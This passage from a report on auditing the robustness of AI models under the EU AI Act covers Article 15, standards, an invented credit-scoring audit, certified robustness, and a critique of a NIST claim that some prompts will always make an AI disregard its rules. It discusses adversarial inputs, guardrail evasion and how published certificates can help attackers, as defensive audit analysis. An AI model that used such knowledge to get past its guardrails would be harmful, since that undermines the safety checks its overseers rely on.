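For most auditors, the easiest check is to run a second verifier. If two tools each approve 1% of false properties and their errors are unrelated, both will approve the same false property only 0.01% of the time. If the errors come from a shared library, both will approve it 1% of the time, so the second tool adds nothing. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared an error of this kind on the average-pooling networks.

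Shared code is still common. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all use Gurobi. An auditor who wants independent confirmation therefore has to compare the tools' components and record their exact versions, since a later correction may invalidate a result. The auditor can also use Zhou and colleagues' method to train a few small networks with the same types of layer as the audited model and plant counterexamples in them. If the verifier approves any of these networks despite a planted counterexample, its proofs about the audited model are not reliable.

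## A robustness audit under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of robustness. But neither the Act nor any standard that currently has legal force under it specifies how large a change a system must withstand or how often it may fail. The company that sells the system must choose and justify those figures.

### What Article 15 requires

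Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, each to an appropriate level, and to stay that way throughout their lifecycle. Under its second paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these levels, which the paragraph itself does not specify.

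The EU AI Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* links robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and cybersecurity to deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. Paragraph 5 of the article requires measures against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but only "where appropriate", so a provider can argue that its system does not need any.

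This classification matters because of an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), under which a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The recitals limit this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers. An auditor should therefore check whether the declaration covers adversarial examples, since a product with secure logins and regular updates can still contain a model that small input changes can fool.

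### Who must comply, and when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The legislators said the main reasons were delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations.

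Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore buy a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without it having to meet Article 15.

Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. It would cover a loan model like the one Cartella and colleagues attacked if a lender used it in the EU, but probably not their commercial fraud detector.

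The provider, the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, is mainly responsible for compliance. According to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, providers will show compliance through a quality management system and a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself, checking its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and signing a declaration. According to the amendment's recitals, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies.

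The Act therefore does not require an independent robustness audit before a credit-scoring system goes on sale. National authorities can inspect the system later, and Owotogbe and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching a provider's obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Standards without a pass mark

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn general requirements into technical ones. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

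European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, was available. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. It is not a robustness standard, though it can help a provider organise its testing.

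The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists it with the date January 2027. The final version could still set a measure or a minimum score.

Whoever writes that standard will strongly influence what "appropriate" means. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on some AI standards if the consultation stage (the Enquiry) has a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will address any comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the robustness standard, a researcher who points out a flawed test may have to wait until the second version for a correction. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around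 development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about this work.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, as Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* describes it, provides background on existing methods. It distinguishes three kinds:

- Statistical methods measure performance on test data and express how confident the tester can be in the result.
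- Formal methods prove a property over a whole set of inputs.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The stated scope of each part covers only methods, with no required radius or accuracy. The series is about neural networks, so it does not directly cover the tree ensembles common in credit scoring.

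### What practitioners want from an audit

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of what researchers and practitioners think a robustness audit should include. They narrowed 2,890 records to 74 publications and derived 43 requirements in 16 categories from them. They then surveyed 128 practitioners, each of whom rated every requirement, for a total of 5,504 ratings. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement, and the researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported.

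The practitioners also made 586 substantive comments. In response, the researchers refined the wording and added a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, which the practitioners have not rated.

The survey is good evidence that people in the field consider the requirements relevant. It does not show that following them leads to better verdicts, because nobody has yet tested them in real audits. Researchers could test them by giving two groups of auditors the same models with planted weaknesses, like those Zhou and colleagues built for verifiers, and letting only one group use the requirements. If that group found more of the weaknesses or made fewer unsupported claims, the result would show that the requirements improve audits.

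### A credit-scoring claim

An invented example shows how an audit could work while there is no official pass mark. A company plans to sell lenders a tree-based model in January 2028, so Article 15 will apply. The model gives each loan application a risk score from 0 to 1, and the system rejects applications that score above 0.20. The company makes this claim:

"Version 3.2, with a threshold of 0.20, rejects at least 60% of applications from people who would default, even if they overstate their income by up to 10%, understate their housing costs by up to 20% and choose any of the six loan purposes on the form. It approves at least 85% of unaltered applications from people who would repay."

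The second sentence prevents the company from meeting the first by rejecting nearly everyone.

The auditor tests the claim on a random sample of 3,000 past loans, of which 300 ended in default. The sample leaves out applicants whom lenders turned down, and no attack or proof can show whether they would have repaid a loan. If past lenders rejected most applicants with short credit histories, the auditor will learn little about how the model treats such people.

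The threat model assumes that applicants know everything about the model but can alter only the three fields they report themselves. It limits changes in income to 10% because lenders separately compare stated income with bank statements and question larger differences.

The perturbation set therefore leaves out applicants who forge their statements, use someone else's identity, or pay off a credit card for a few weeks to improve their credit record. Researchers disagree about whether borrowers control their card balances (see the section on the fraud detector). The auditor could run a second test that includes changes to these balances, but should report its result separately because it concerns a different claim.

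### What black-box access hides

The company has the model file, but an outside auditor may have only black-box access, which would make a proof impractical here.

For an applicant with an income of €30,000 and monthly housing costs of €1,000, the allowed changes include 3,001 whole-euro incomes, 201 housing costs and six purposes, which combine to give about 3.6 million versions of the application. If the 234 defaulted applications that the model rejects are all similar to this one, there are about 850 million versions to check. At ten queries per second, checking them all would take over two and a half years.

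With the model file, the auditor can run the same kind of exact check that would suit the intrusion detector, testing one application from each region between the trees' thresholds. Suppose 30 thresholds lie within the allowed range of incomes and 12 within the range of housing costs. The auditor then needs 31 × 13 × 6 = 2,418 tests for this application and about 566,000 for all 234. At 1,000 tests per second, the check takes less than ten minutes.

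Black-box access also prevents the auditor from learning:

- whether the answers come from version 3.2 or from another model that the company has connected to the auditor's account
- whether the 3,000 test loans were part of the training data, which would make the results look too good
- how many defaults the model learned from, and so whether it is likely to be weak on rare kinds of borrower
- whether a failure is isolated or comes from a rule that affects thousands of other applications.

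Even complete access has limits, since theoretical work has shown that a model can pass efficient tests and still contain hidden weaknesses.

The Act gives national authorities more access than a hired auditor would normally have. They can demand the documentation and training data, and can ask for the source code if other checks prove insufficient. When a provider builds on another company's technology, that supplier must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, a supplier that breaks this rule can be fined. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The rule gives an independent auditor no direct right to access, so the audit contract has to provide it.

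### From test results to a verdict

The auditor in the example obtains the model file and runs three checks on the 300 loans that ended in default.

| Check | Applications still rejected | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 234 | 78% |
| Query-based attack | 216 | 72% |
| Exact check of every combination | 192 | 64% |

The attack missed 24 applications that an applicant could have altered successfully. An auditor with only black-box access would have known that the robust share was at most 72%, and could not have confirmed or refuted the claim of 60%. The exact check confirms the claim for these applications, because the robust share is 64%, which is above the required share.

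The evidence is not quite strong enough to show that the model will catch at least 60% of defaults among future applicants. It correctly classified 192 of 300 defaults, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 69%, so the true share could be below 60%. At the same success rate, the auditor would need roughly 600 defaults to raise the lower end of the interval to 60%. The claim about good borrowers rests on more data. The model approved 2,376 of the 2,700 people who repaid, or 88%, with an interval of about 87% to 89%.

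A model can also be less robust for some groups than its average suggests, as the section on rare classes explained. Suppose 20 of the 300 defaults were loans to self-employed people, and the model still rejected only six of those 20 applications in the exact check. That is 30%, with an interval of about 15% to 52%. The overall claim would still be true for the tested loans, but a lender with many self-employed customers should not rely on it.

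The auditor might therefore conclude: "The evidence supports the claim for the tested loans and the three named fields. It does not establish that the system will reject 60% of future defaulters under attack. Protection appears much weaker for self-employed applicants. The audit did not cover forged documents, identity fraud or changes to credit records."

A simpler compliance check could miss all of this. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists yes-or-no questions about evidence, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and limits and completed robustness test reports. This helps find missing documents, but the company could answer "yes" after running only the query-based attack, or only a badly configured attack like the one with a 0% success rate in Cartella and colleagues' first test.

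The verdict also depends on the company's choice of 60%. The first and last rows of the table differ by 42 loans. If each default costs a lender €5,000, the allowed lies could add up to €210,000 in losses for every 300 would-be defaulters. A lender can decide whether that is acceptable, but the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a pass mark based only on lenders' losses may overlook. For example, a company could improve its robustness score by lowering the threshold, but honest applicants would then lose loans they could have repaid. The auditor should therefore report how both figures in the claim change with the threshold.

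The result covers only the scoring model and the three fields, but the lender's full system may include other software that reads the bank statements, calculates the ratio of repayments to income and passes the application to an employee. If the document reader accepts forged statements, an applicant can exceed the 10% limit. If the software rounds or recalculates a field differently from the auditor's copy, even the exact check may not apply to the lender's system. The auditor can reduce this second risk by running a sample of the altered applications through the full system.

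### Does a certificate make a system secure?

The exact check is a kind of certificate, because it proves that no allowed change gets any of the 192 applications accepted. A lender cannot conclude from this that the system can recognise applications that someone has altered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn against this kind of conclusion in *Position*, arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply model security and that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

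A certificate can exist around a wrong prediction. It does not establish that the class is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. For example, a randomised classifier might output the same class for every input, with 75% of the vote. This classifier is useless, but smoothing would certify every one of its predictions.

With the linear classifier from the first section, an attacked input can have a larger certified radius than the original. The input (1, 0.2) belongs to class A and has an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. An attacker who moves it by 0.5 in the worst direction reaches (0.7, 0.6), where the score is −1.5 and the output is B. The distance from that point to the boundary is 1.5/5 = 0.3. A system that treated a large radius as a sign of safety would rate the attacked input as safer than the original.

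Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. If a system reveals that an input has a certified radius of 0.2, an attacker knows that smaller changes are useless and can start the search at 0.2. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is a reason for auditors to publish totals and keep each application's radius confidential.

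Their argument is weaker against certified accuracy, which counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly. The classifier that always gives the same answer would have a low certified accuracy on any test set with several equally common classes. An auditor can calculate certified accuracy because the test data include the right answers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that academic papers assume these answers are known, but they are mainly concerned with deployed systems, where they are not.

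A certificate can also be useful in deployment if the limit on the attacker is realistic. Suppose the lender receives an application stating an income of €33,000, and the model would approve it for all six purposes at every true income and housing cost consistent with the allowed lies. Then a lie within those limits cannot have changed the decision. In the linear example, the certificate of 0.3 was true but did not apply, because the attacker had moved the input by 0.5. Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that a certificate alone does not guarantee security, but it can be a sound part of a guarantee if other controls enforce the limit on the attacker.

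### NIST's proof and continuous monitoring

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. According to the announcement, there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. If this were true of every model, it would seem to rule out lasting claims of robustness.

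In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers a policy that forbids certain text prompts to a language model, and a checker that confirms a statement only if it is true and the checker receives a valid proof of it. Vassilev proves that for any such checker, there is a true statement related to the forbidden prompts that the checker cannot confirm, whatever proof it receives.

The first version of the theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length, unlimited computing power and infinitely many forbidden prompts. The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and has four steps:

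1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one prompt. A program could then try every prompt with every possible proof until the checker confirmed one, and output that prompt.
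3. This program needs only enough space to store n, plus a fixed amount for the rest of its code. Storing the number one million takes just 20 bits, so for a large enough n, the program is much shorter than n bits.
4. The short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement.

A second version covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than potentially harmful prompts, and that the system has every algorithm that outputs text up to that length. In one of the proof's two cases, the chosen statement is false. The checker correctly fails to confirm it, but this case does not provide the true but unprovable statement that the theorem says exists.

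The larger problem is that the theorem does not support the announcement, in which Vassilev asserts that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would block it. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a simple finite rule that nothing can evade, although it would make the system useless. A proof that every useful guardrail fails would need an assumption about which prompts the system must answer, and this proof has none.

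The theorem does not affect the credit-scoring audit either, because the auditor's claim covered only a limited set of changes to particular applications, and the auditor checked every combination that could matter.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The repeated failure of published defences, including the twelve for language models that Nasr and colleagues examined, supports this advice better than the proof does. For a credit-scoring system, the main reason to keep checking is that the model, its users and the software around it will change.

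### When to audit again

Owotogbe and colleagues note that changes in the data, the model or the conditions of use can make earlier evidence less representative. An audit report can list in advance which changes invalidate which results. For the credit-scoring system, the list might look like this:

| Change | Result that no longer holds | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model | All measured shares | All tests, on loans not used in training |
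| A lender raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 | All measured shares, although the model file is the same | Both parts of the claim at the new threshold |
| A lender stops checking bank statements | The 10% limit on income | The exact check with a larger limit |
| Lenders offer loans to a new group of customers | The estimate for future applicants | All tests on a new sample |
| A supplier updates the software that prepares the fields | The match between the audited and deployed systems | A test of the complete system |

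The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, the provider can describe changes in advance, and those changes do not count as substantial modifications. A version that needs no new conformity assessment can still have a different robust share from the version the auditor tested.

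The exact check takes less than ten minutes in this case, so the company could repeat it on every new version and withhold any that falls below 60%. Collecting new test data is slower, since a lender may have to wait months or years to learn which borrowers default.

The same delay makes attacks hard to notice after the system goes on sale, because a successful lie looks like an ordinary approval until the borrower stops paying. The Act requires providers to have a plan for monitoring systems in use, and the Commission must publish guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027. Lenders can look for earlier signs, such as an unusual number of applicants who state incomes just above one of the model's thresholds. Such a cluster may mean that applicants have learned how the model works, so the auditor should check whether they are also changing fields that the first audit treated as fixed.
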